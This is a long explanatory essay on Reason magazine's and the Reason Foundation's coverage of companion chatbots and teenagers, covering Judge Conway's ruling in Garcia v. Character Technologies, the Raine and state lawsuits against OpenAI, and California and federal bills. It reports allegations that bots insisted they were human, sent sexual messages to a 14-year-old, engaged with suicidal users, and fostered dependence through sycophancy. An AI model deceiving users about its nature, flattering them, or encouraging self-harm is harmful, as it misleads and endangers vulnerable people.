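# Reason magazine on AI chatbots, teenagers and the regulation of companion bots

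## What is Reason, and what has it published about chatbots and teenagers?

Reason is a libertarian American magazine of politics and culture, which means, roughly, that its writers want government to interfere as little as possible in people's lives. Since 2025 it has run a series of articles on AI chatbots and what the law should do about teenagers who confide in them. Two suicides prompted much of the debate. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after long exchanges with a bot on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after talking with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued, and legislators in California and in Congress wrote bills to restrict bots that act as a minor's friend or partner. Reason's writers have mostly opposed the lawsuits and the bills, arguing that a chatbot's maker should not be liable for what a user does after a conversation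 and that the bills would do more harm than good.

### Three voices on one website

Reason began publishing in 1968 and now puts out a monthly print edition, a news site, videos and podcasts. Its publisher, the Reason Foundation, is a nonprofit founded in 1978. The Foundation is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and corporations, and by sales of its publications. It also runs a think tank, whose analysts write for policymakers about particular bills.

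Those analysts have also written about chatbots, in a drier tone than the journalists. Reason Foundation's *California needs tech solutions, not just poorly defined AI regulations* is a commentary on AB 1064, a strict California bill that the governor vetoed in October 2025. It argues that the bill's sponsors left "emotional attachment" undefined, and that no current software can reliably tell a child who is playing pretend from one who is forming a real bond. The commentary treats harmful attachment as a real problem but proposes joint research by universities and technology firms as a better answer. A later backgrounder, Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, examines a federal bill in the same way. Both documents come from the think tank, even when they are quoted as "Reason". The magazine's journalists reach similar conclusions, but they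 write opinion journalism and are more willing to tell people to calm down.

The Volokh Conspiracy is more independent still. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, and Alexander Volokh started this group blog in 2002, and almost all of its contributors teach law. They are not Reason employees and have sole editorial control. They ask readers not to ascribe their views to the magazine, or the magazine's to them. The blog spent nearly four years at the Washington Post before it moved to Reason's site in December 2017, as LawNext (2017) reported. In the blog post *Our move to (paywall-free!) Reason from The Washington Post*, Volokh explained that they moved because the Post had tightened its paywall and its editors had started cutting vulgar words out of the bloggers' quotations. He also warned readers that Reason's editorial stance differed from the blog's.

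People understandably still confuse the magazine with the Volokh Conspiracy blog. In June 2026, Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Archives*, the page that collects the site's AI coverage, listed a post by Volokh between two magazine articles about data centers, and only a credit line distinguished it from them. The post concerned twelve ChatGPT liability suits that a San Francisco court had consolidated. The magazine's journalists also borrow from the Volokh Conspiracy; their article on the Setzer case ends with a passage that Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, wrote for the blog.

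### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot, or AI companion, is an AI system that keeps up a humanlike, continuing relationship with its user. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes a reply by picking a likely next word, adding it to the conversation so far, and repeating this until the reply is complete. The companionship comes from what the company builds around the model, not from word prediction itself.

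The company, or often another user, writes a persona for the bot, which is a short description of a character with a name, a history and a way of talking. The software places that description before the conversation, and the model replies in character by predicting what would plausibly follow. The bot that Setzer talked to played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the software has to feed it the earlier messages every time. When the history grows too long, or the user comes back a week later, the software can instead supply saved notes about things like an exam on Thursday or a fight with a sister, and the user feels known.

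Critics give the bluntest descriptions of how chatbots are designed for continued use. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner lists remembered details, simulated emotion and "constant validation", and says the resulting dependence is the business model. A company that earns money from subscriptions or attention has a motive to keep people talking, but that is weak evidence about what any particular product does. People also grow attached to much cruder software. The Reason Foundation commentary describes ELIZA, an MIT program of the 1960s that did little more than turn users' statements into generic questions, yet users confided in it. So attachment alone doesn't prove manipulative design. Still, if a program that simple could get adults to confide in it, one with a persona and a memory could plausibly do it better with a lonely 14-year-old.

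A general assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same kind of model as a companion bot. Its maker sets it up for tasks like explaining, drafting and searching, and gives it no fixed character to play. But ChatGPT can also carry facts over from one chat to the next, and it will play a role if asked. The two differ more in set-up and use than in the underlying technology, which is why each law draws the line between them in a different place.

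### How many teenagers use them

The same overlap makes the survey figures hard to compare. The most careful survey is from the Pew Research Center, which polled 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of them use chatbots of some kind. Of all the teenagers polled, 57% had used one to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, which covers the same poll, reports that 48% use chatbots several times a week or more.

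The figure that campaigners quote most is much higher. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that advises families on media and is openly worried about these products. Its founder, James Steyer, described a generation "replacing human connection with machines" in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. But 72% is a larger share than Pew found using any chatbot some months later. The two polls had different samples and wording, and the Common Sense questionnaire counted ChatGPT or Claude as a companion whenever a teenager used it like one. The 72% probably includes many teenagers who had once chatted idly with a homework tool. The share with an artificial boyfriend or confidant is surely far lower.

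*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a later Common Sense Media report, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, rising to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Asked which AI they used most, 40% of the children named ChatGPT, far more than named anything else. Of those who used AI in any form, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of the whole sample. A quarter of that group said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

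That is well above Pew's 12%, but the gap may not mean much, because "discussing feelings" is a looser phrase than "emotional support", the children were on average younger, and half a year had passed between the surveys. Between one in eight and one in three young Americans have talked to a chatbot about something personal, probably a general assistant in most cases. Neither question separates out the smaller group who keep up a relationship with a persona, as Setzer did.

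A May 2026 Reason column cites the Pew survey second-hand. It quotes two analysts at the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, who use the schoolwork figure to measure what teenagers would lose under a federal ban on AI companions. The figure is relevant only if the ban's wording is broad enough to cover chatbots that help with homework. If it isn't, the 16% and 12% figures are the relevant ones, and the loss looks much smaller.

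### The articles

Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a senior editor who writes the magazine's *Sex & Tech* newsletter, wrote half of the main pieces, which are listed below in order of publication.

- 2025, after a May ruling in the suit by Setzer's mother: Reason's *A Teen Killed Himself After Talking to a Chatbot*. Thesis: a chatbot's output is expressive speech, and making its developer liable for harm would leave the industry to the richest firms.
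- 12 September 2025: Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots*, on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate bill called the CHAT Act. Thesis: restrictions could cut young people off from bots that help them, and so put more of them at risk.
- 15 October 2025: Brown (2025), in *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, wrote in the week that OpenAI's Sam Altman announced erotica for verified adults. Thesis: romantic and sexual chatbots will stay a sideline to human relationships for nearly everyone and are no cause for panic.
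- 4 May 2026: Brown (2026), in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids*, took on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would bar under-18s from AI companions. Thesis: the bill would override parents and force every chatbot user in the country to prove their age.
- 11 May 2026: Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, answered a widow's suit against OpenAI. Thesis: neutral answers to ordinary-looking questions are no ground for liability, and penalizing them would push companies to report innocent people to the police.
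- 23 July 2026: Nick Gillespie, in Reason's *Don't blame AI for your own medical problems* (2026), took up a former pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him life-threatening medical advice. Thesis: technology-assisted healthcare is not the problem.

Only four of the six are about minors. The other two are about adults, the 20-year-old Florida State gunman and the pastor. This suggests that the magazine's position on liability never depended on anything particular to teenagers. Its writers discuss whether a child's age should change that position mainly when the subject is sex.

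The coverage is also patchier than one would expect given the amount of litigation and lawmaking. The September 2025 piece mentions Raine's death in a parenthesis in a list of companies. Brown's October column covers a social media bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but doesn't mention SB 243, the companion chatbot law he signed that month. Chatbots are a fairly small part of a much older argument over young people and the internet. The summer 2026 entries in Reason's *Teenagers Archives* include pieces on a proposed British social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds and on an Ohio law that requires parental permission for minors' accounts.

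### The premises behind them

Free speech is the main concern in nearly all of this coverage. The writer on the Setzer case treats a chatbot's words as something users have a right to receive, much as they have a right to read a novel. Brown applies the same idea to the GUARD Act, objecting to the limits it would put on what chatbots can discuss and to the disclaimers it would require.

Parental choice is the premise most likely to persuade readers who are not libertarians. Brown complains that the GUARD Act has no opt-out for families, and quotes Cato analysts Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño on when a child should get a technology: "This decision appropriately belongs with parents, not policymakers." In the Florida State column, Brown cites an April 2026 poll by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, in which 69% of respondents trusted parents to oversee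 minors' social media use and 26% trusted the federal government. The premise has limits, though. Reason also opposed the CHAT Act, which would have required parents to consent before a minor could open an account. That requirement sounds like parental choice written into law, but Reason objected that teenagers might lose access to therapy tools.

Privacy is one reason consent rules fall short of the freedom these writers have in mind. A company must check every user's age to know which ones need a parent's permission. Brown expects these checks to give sensitive documents to verification services that have leaked such data before. The Foundation's analysts add that adults who must show identification can no longer speak anonymously.

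Reason's suspicion of rules that favor large firms is clearest in the Setzer article. The writer argues that if courts hold developers liable, only "highly capitalized firms" will be able to afford the safeguards that protect them from lawsuits, and newcomers will stay out. This is a standard and reasonable argument in economics, since a fixed legal cost weighs more on a small company. But the article has no figures for the cost of those safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the effect would be large or trivial.

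Brown wrote in October 2025 that companies should not design chatbots to get sexually explicit with under-18s, but argued in the same column against making it a federal crime. Brown thought a teenager testing boundaries with a bot was probably safer than one sexting a classmate who might share the messages.

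## Is a chatbot's output protected speech, and should its maker be liable?

Reason developed its position on chatbot liability around one lawsuit. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in federal court in Orlando. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both men had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

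The facts in the court record come from Garcia's complaint, and no jury tested them. Setzer began using the app in April 2023 and, by her account, was addicted to it within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the Daenerys bot and died by suicide.

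Garcia mainly claimed that the app was a defective product, that the company was negligent in releasing it and that it failed to warn parents. Some of the product claims relied on strict liability, under which a defendant can owe damages without proof of carelessness or ill intent, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. She also alleged deceptive trade practices, because many of the bots insisted they were real people.

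Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, its lawyers argued that listeners have a right to receive speech whatever its source. On that view, damages for a chatbot's words would violate its users' rights. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the supporting precedent "a mountain". American courts have repeatedly thrown out suits that blamed a killing or a suicide on a video game, a film or *Dungeons & Dragons*.

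### What Judge Conway decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court once allowed to defend its young male customers' right to equal treatment. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech, and Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it is "at this stage".

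Conway was unhappy with the argument because the lawyers had likened the bots to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining what made them alike. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech, it pointed to the dialogue, plot and characters through which games communicate ideas. Conway wanted a similar explanation of how words strung together by a language model express something.

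She found a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett more helpful. Barrett had considered a social media platform that uses software to remove posts. If the owners decide which message to exclude and the software carries out that decision, the owners have expressed a view. If they use an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts are hateful, it is less obvious that any person has expressed anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

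She left the question open, and the company could have raised its defense again with evidence about how the bots work. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and Garcia had not been present for the conduct she complained of. The other claims, including those against Google, went forward.

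### A missing age check and a harmful reply

The ruling's section on product liability is probably the most useful part for other chatbot makers. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or pictures as products, but the medium that delivers them can be a product. Conway's order draws on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The Lyft app counted as a product because the claim didn't concern any idea expressed in it. Conway applied the same rule to Character.AI, so Garcia could bring product claims over defects in the app, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

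Garcia alleged that Character.AI never confirmed its users' ages. She would have had to prove that a sensible design included an age check and that a check would have prevented her son's death. A jury could decide both points without judging anything the bots wrote. The second would have been harder to prove than it sounds, because the app was rated 12 and up until August 2024, and a check that merely enforced that rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have needed to show that the company should have set a higher age limit or built a tamer version for teenagers, and the reason for doing either is what the bots say.

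If a user tells a bot he wants to die and the bot encourages him, the harm comes from the meaning of the words, so under Conway's rule the reply itself is not a defective product. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tyler Tone (2026) of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) describes an older dispute of this kind. In 1988, two foragers ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming the book was a defective product, and a federal appeals court ruled against them.

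A good lawyer would instead argue that the app had a design defect because it had no system for noticing a suicidal user and stopping the role-play. Conway's order doesn't settle who would win this argument. Her list of design complaints includes the bots' human mannerisms, but a typed "um" is made of words like any other reply. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Every reply depends on the app's design, so a later judge who took her reasoning literally could erase the distinction between the design and the bot's words.

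Garcia's negligence claim had a broader basis. Conway held that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that it could control that risk. Under this reasoning, a harmful reply could again become part of a case, and the free speech defense would then matter a great deal.

### Reason's speech argument

Reason dismissed Conway's question about the status of a language model's output as "an intractable philosophical question and a red herring". It argued that the output is expressive speech because the First Amendment protects the communication of ideas and experiences. In Reason's view, Garcia's complaint that a bot sent her son sexual material admits that the bot communicated ideas to him, "albeit inappropriate ones".

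The opening premise is close to settled law, at least for things that people make. In the video game case, the Supreme Court said that communicating ideas through characters and dialogue "suffices" for protection, but people wrote those games. Reason's writer took the broader version from a 1997 Texas ruling about a Tupac Shakur album. Conway had cited that ruling only to show that audiences have rights too. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting Garcia, which argued that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. That would mean the output can convey ideas without being anyone's speech. The brief also pointed out that copyright law denies protection to work no human created.

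Other defenders of chatbot speech have a better answer to this than Reason does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief that traced the human choices behind a chatbot's reply. People select the training data, reward some answers over others and write the standing instructions that a model follows. The user's messages also shape the reply. EFF warned that if none of this had protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticize it. The account fits a companion bot fairly well, since somebody had to write the description of Daenerys. But Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

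EFF also argued that people have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right to say it. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, listeners' interests are probably the strongest reason to protect AI output. Reason hints at the same idea by quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's line that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, not speakers. Listeners' rights are a sounder basis for Reason's conclusion than Garcia's supposed admission.

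Plaintiffs may argue in the alternative, so Garcia could say that the chatbot's words harmed her son through their meaning and also that they were only statistical output, though the two claims fit together awkwardly. Her description of what happened to him did not concede any legal point. She told the court that even if the output was speech, free speech protections would not cover harmful output of this kind, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

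Reason's writer then adds, in parentheses, that this speech was obscene for a minor under a Florida statute on computer pornography. Obscenity is one of the few categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, so if the remark is right, the defense fails for the sexual messages. The remark also goes further than Conway did. The provision she quoted bans simulating sexual activity live online for someone under 16. She let the claim proceed because neither side had offered more than bare assertions about whether the chats did that. None of this would affect a claim based on the conversations about suicide.

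Even if every step of the argument is correct, makers could still be liable, because people pay damages for defamation and fraud, which are also speech. EFF accepted that the law can address the harms chatbots cause if the rules are tailored to those harms. Reason moves from the claim that chatbot output is speech to the dangers of liability without discussing what a maker owes the user.

Jane Bambauer, whose words close the Reason article, took up that question in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, her Volokh Conspiracy post on the ruling. She criticized Conway's speech analysis at least as harshly as Reason did. She wrote that a superhero film would still be speech even if a studio made it purely to give audiences what they want, and that words answering a person's own questions are, if anything, more expressive. She also pointed out that Conway called chatbot output "expressions" later in the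 same order. But Reason left out her view that the product analysis was correct because it confined Garcia to complaints about things like the missing age check and the lack of a filter for indecent content.

Bambauer objected to a wider duty of care. In the lines Reason quotes, she calls the death a tragedy, but "not enough of a reason to saddle a promising industry" with a duty to protect all people from "their own expressive explorations". *Negligent AI Speech*, an earlier paper of hers, builds on a similar idea, that people have always given one another bad advice on a very large scale and the law has had to adjust to that. This is persuasive for adults who know what they are talking to, but less so for a 14-year-old who, Garcia alleged, did not understand that the bot wasn't real.

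Garcia's best reply is that she could have a case even if the chatbot's output is protected speech, because an app can still lack an age check or a way to report a disturbing conversation. Bambauer agrees with her on those claims, and Reason's only answer is the cost to the industry.

### Would liability protect the big firms?

Reason fears that liability would favor big firms, but how much it would do so depends on the kind of liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes negligence as a flexible standard, under which developers must take the precautions a reasonably prudent developer would take in the circumstances. A student who builds a homework bot would presumably need to take fewer precautions than a company that offers romantic role-play to millions. Strict liability is harsher because even careful developers can be held liable, and Reason's worry about newcomers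 is more convincing there.

The defendants in this case were also well funded. Character Technologies raised $193 million in 2023, and Conway let Garcia pursue Google, one of the richest companies in the industry, as the maker of a component part. Such liability could still hurt startups indirectly, because a cloud provider that might have to pay damages over a customer's chatbot has a reason to demand expensive safeguards from small customers or turn them away.

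Another argument for limiting AI liability is historical. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media all developed with limits on their makers' liability. This is a respectable argument, but legislatures wrote the main protections of that kind after weighing particular risks. A First Amendment ruling would take the decision about AI away from them.

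### The settlement and Character.AI's new limits

Reason predicted that Conway's ruling would set "a major precedent" unless the parties settled first. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a binding precedent would have needed an appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early decisions about a new technology influence later law and urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal, but she declined.

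In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and JURIST reported that the parties had 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. By March, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a defense of chatbot speech from the think tank TechFreedom, listed the case as settled. The appeals court never ruled on the speech question, and no jury decided whether the app caused Setzer's death. The case therefore did not set the "major precedent" Reason had mentioned, though lawyers can still cite the order and other judges may find it persuasive.

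Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce new age checks. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories, for example. Garcia had called the app defective for lacking a safeguard, and the company now adopted something close to it. This makes it hard to argue that age checks were impractical, at least for a company of that size. It doesn't prove that the 2023 app was defective, and the new limits also took open-ended chat away from teenagers who had come to no harm, which is the kind of loss Reason worries about.

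### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, three months after Conway's order. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged their son's suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They also alleged that it had made him dependent through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Conway's distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy than to a missing age check. Sycophancy appears only in the words ChatGPT writes, but it comes from how the company built the model, so a court could plausibly call it either a defect or expression.

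In its defense, filed that November, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it. A jury that accepted this argument could find for OpenAI without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

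Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In the announcement *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office accused them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. Quartz (2026) reported that the suit includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence and two of product liability. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an AEI commentary from September, Calvert (2026) expected the suit to become a model for other plaintiffs whether or not it succeeds.

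Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

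None of Reason's main articles on chatbots discusses the Raine suit or the state cases. The closest is Brown's column on the widow's suit over the Florida State shooting. That suit is now at the same stage as Garcia's was when Conway ruled. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss it, saying that the company could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Bambauer's line about people's "own expressive explorations" does not help OpenAI much here, because the person who died had not been talking to the chatbot.

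Reason's argument from the Garcia case applies to only some of the states' claims. Florida's negligence and product claims raise the same speech questions as Garcia's did. The deception claims mostly concern OpenAI's own statements to the public, and states may punish misleading advertising whether or not a language model's output is protected speech. Harmful conversations would be used as evidence that the company's assurances were false, and the First Amendment doesn't generally stop a court from using words as evidence.

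Garcia's own deception claim was more vulnerable to the speech defense, because much of the alleged deception came from the bots, which insisted they were human. She also had to allege that her son was deceived and harmed. A state seeking penalties for misleading advertising generally doesn't have to link the advertising to one person's death, so OpenAI's defense against the Raines would help the company less in such a case.

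The worry about small firms is also weaker here. Building a chatbot that is safe for children may take money and engineers, but any startup can hold off on advertising its chatbot as safe until it has good grounds for the claim.

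## What do the companion-bot laws require, and what does Reason object to?

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. Reason magazine seems to have published nothing on either bill, so the criticism of AB 1064 comes from the Reason Foundation's policy staff. The magazine has focused on Congress, particularly the GUARD Act.

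### SB 243

The California Legislature's law *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants. Because a system only has to be "capable" of meeting social needs, the definition probably covers ChatGPT.

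Every company that offers such a bot must have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the company must tell users that it isn't one. The company must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

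The company has extra duties toward users it knows are minors. It must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The last duty covers sexual images and replies "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct", so most written sexual role-play seems to fall outside it. Yet Newsom's message on AB 1064, reprinted in the California Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), described SB 243 as preventing chatbots from producing sexually explicit material.

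The law doesn't require companies to find out who is a minor. Adults therefore avoid the identity checks Reason objects to, but the law does little to protect a 14-year-old who lies about his birthday.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Several advocacy groups thought the bill too weak and withdrew their support after legislators pared it back, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

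### AB 1064

An archive of AI laws keeps the stricter bill as it passed, under the title AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). It would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the bot was "not foreseeably capable" of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
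- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexual interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement at the expense of the other safeguards

The test was what a bot could do, whether or not it had done it. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation without showing that any child was hurt. Children and parents could also have sued, including for punitive damages, but only if they showed actual harm.

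No company can guarantee that its language model will never give a bad reply. The word "foreseeably" would have given companies some leeway, but nobody knew how much. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of a user with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot for weight-loss tips without mentioning the disorder. Ordinary advice might then count as encouragement.

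Newsom agreed that the bill was too broad. He wrote that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies.

Newsom's fear was reasonable but probably overstated, because the bill covered a chatbot only if it retained information about the user to personalize the conversation, asked unprompted emotional questions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have avoided the bill by dropping any one of these features. Stopping a bot from asking teenagers unprompted questions about their feelings is much less drastic than shutting teenagers out. But it would have been harder to guarantee that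 a general assistant never asked such questions, and according to the California Assembly's analysis, the definition did cover the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

The Reason Foundation's commentary describes an earlier draft of the bill, which would have created an oversight board and a public registry of "high-risk" systems, and banned bots that foster "ongoing emotional attachment". The legislature had removed all of this by the time the bill reached Newsom, so the Foundation's complaint that nobody had defined "emotional attachment" doesn't apply to the bill he vetoed. The Foundation also predicted that companies would strip out emotional language until a bot could no longer discuss *Harry Potter*, which seems unlikely under the final list.

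But the Foundation's general worries about vague wording and age checks still apply. "Prioritizing validation" over accuracy is about as vague as "emotional attachment". From January 2027, companies would have had to treat users as children unless they had "reasonably determined" otherwise, which would have pushed them toward checking everyone's age.

### The two versions of the GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with 18 colleagues. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, but replaced its entire text. The U.S. Senate's official print, *GUARD Act* (2025), shows the old wording struck out and the new wording below it.

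Reason's two arms give different maximum penalties because they draw on different versions of the GUARD Act. Reason Foundation's backgrounder, *The Senate’s GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, gives $100,000 per offense, the figure in the October 2025 text. Brown's column, after a correction, gives $250,000, which comes from the replacement text and is the current maximum.

However, the clauses Brown quotes come from the old text, and the committee rewrote several of the clauses Brown objected to. The mix-up is understandable, because the column appeared four days after the committee's vote and a week before the date on the official print.

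The bill has not become law. The legislative tracker Bill Sponsor shows no floor vote and no action since 11 May, when the bill went onto the Senate's calendar. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that by mid-November Hawley was promoting other measures, including one to help victims of online child abuse sue platforms.

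### Would it ban friendly chatbots?

Brown first objects that the ban on AI companions would cover any chatbot with a friendly manner. The old definition covered any chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or "interpersonal or emotional interaction", which could describe almost any polite chatbot. Brown was therefore right about the text in the column.

The new definition is narrower, and friendliness alone no longer makes a chatbot a companion. To count as a companion, a chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also show persistent affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as something like a fictional character with a lasting persona.

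ChatGPT could still count as a companion bot, because a sympathetic answer to a teenager who describes a breakup is arguably an emotional interaction involving a disclosure. OpenAI could then block minors altogether or give them a version that avoids discussing feelings. The Cato Institute's analysts warn that teenagers could lose homework help, but that would happen only if OpenAI blocked them.

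Senator Ted Cruz raised a similar worry in committee. Hawley answered that the bill doesn't ban all chatbots for minors but stops them from pushing sexual material or encouraging self-harm. Brown called this "incredibly disingenuous", which is harsh but has a basis. Hawley was right that many chatbots would remain legal, but he left out the ban on companions. His office's press release, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), lists that ban as one of the bill's main provisions.

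### Parents and the opt-out

The new text doesn't address Brown's second objection. Under section 6, once an age check identifies a user as a minor, the company "shall prohibit" access to any AI companion. Parents can't consent on the child's behalf, and the Reason Foundation adds that the bill makes no allowance for older teenagers. The bill would bar a 17-year-old whose parents have tried a product and approve of it, just as it would bar a 10-year-old.

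Supporters cite the bill's findings, which describe companion bots as exploiting "the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". If every companion bot does this, a parent's permission doesn't make them safe, just as it doesn't make cigarettes safe. But the findings assert the harm without evidence that every companion bot causes it.

Reason opposed the CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, even though it contained a consent rule, the obvious compromise. The bill would also have blocked minors from sexually explicit companions and required immediate alerts to parents if a child expressed suicidal thoughts. Reason's objection about therapy tools came from Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who complained that the bill grouped "therapeutic communication" with companion bots.

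The Reason Foundation raises a different problem with the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would require family accounts for children under 13 and parental consent for older teenagers. Besides checking ages, a company would have to verify who each child's parents are, probably from identity documents or face scans. The Foundation would rather have Congress reward companies for offering good parental controls. That position is coherent, but voluntary controls don't help a child whose parents have never heard of the app.

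Husted tried again in July 2026, when he and Senator Andy Kim introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### Identity checks for everyone

Brown's third objection is about privacy. The October 2025 text required an account and an age check for every user of every AI chatbot, adults included. Both versions exempt bots that can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose, such as tracking parcels, but a shop's bot that used a general model and could talk about anything would not have been exempt. Brown quoted the campaign group Fight for the Future, which overstated the requirement's reach in thinking it would cover any company with a customer service bot and even a blog with a comment section.

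The committee then limited the checks to AI companions, which removes most of the objection as Brown stated it. How much remains again depends on whether ChatGPT and its rivals count as companions. If they do, their makers would have to freeze existing accounts, and a very large number of people would have to prove they were adults to regain access.

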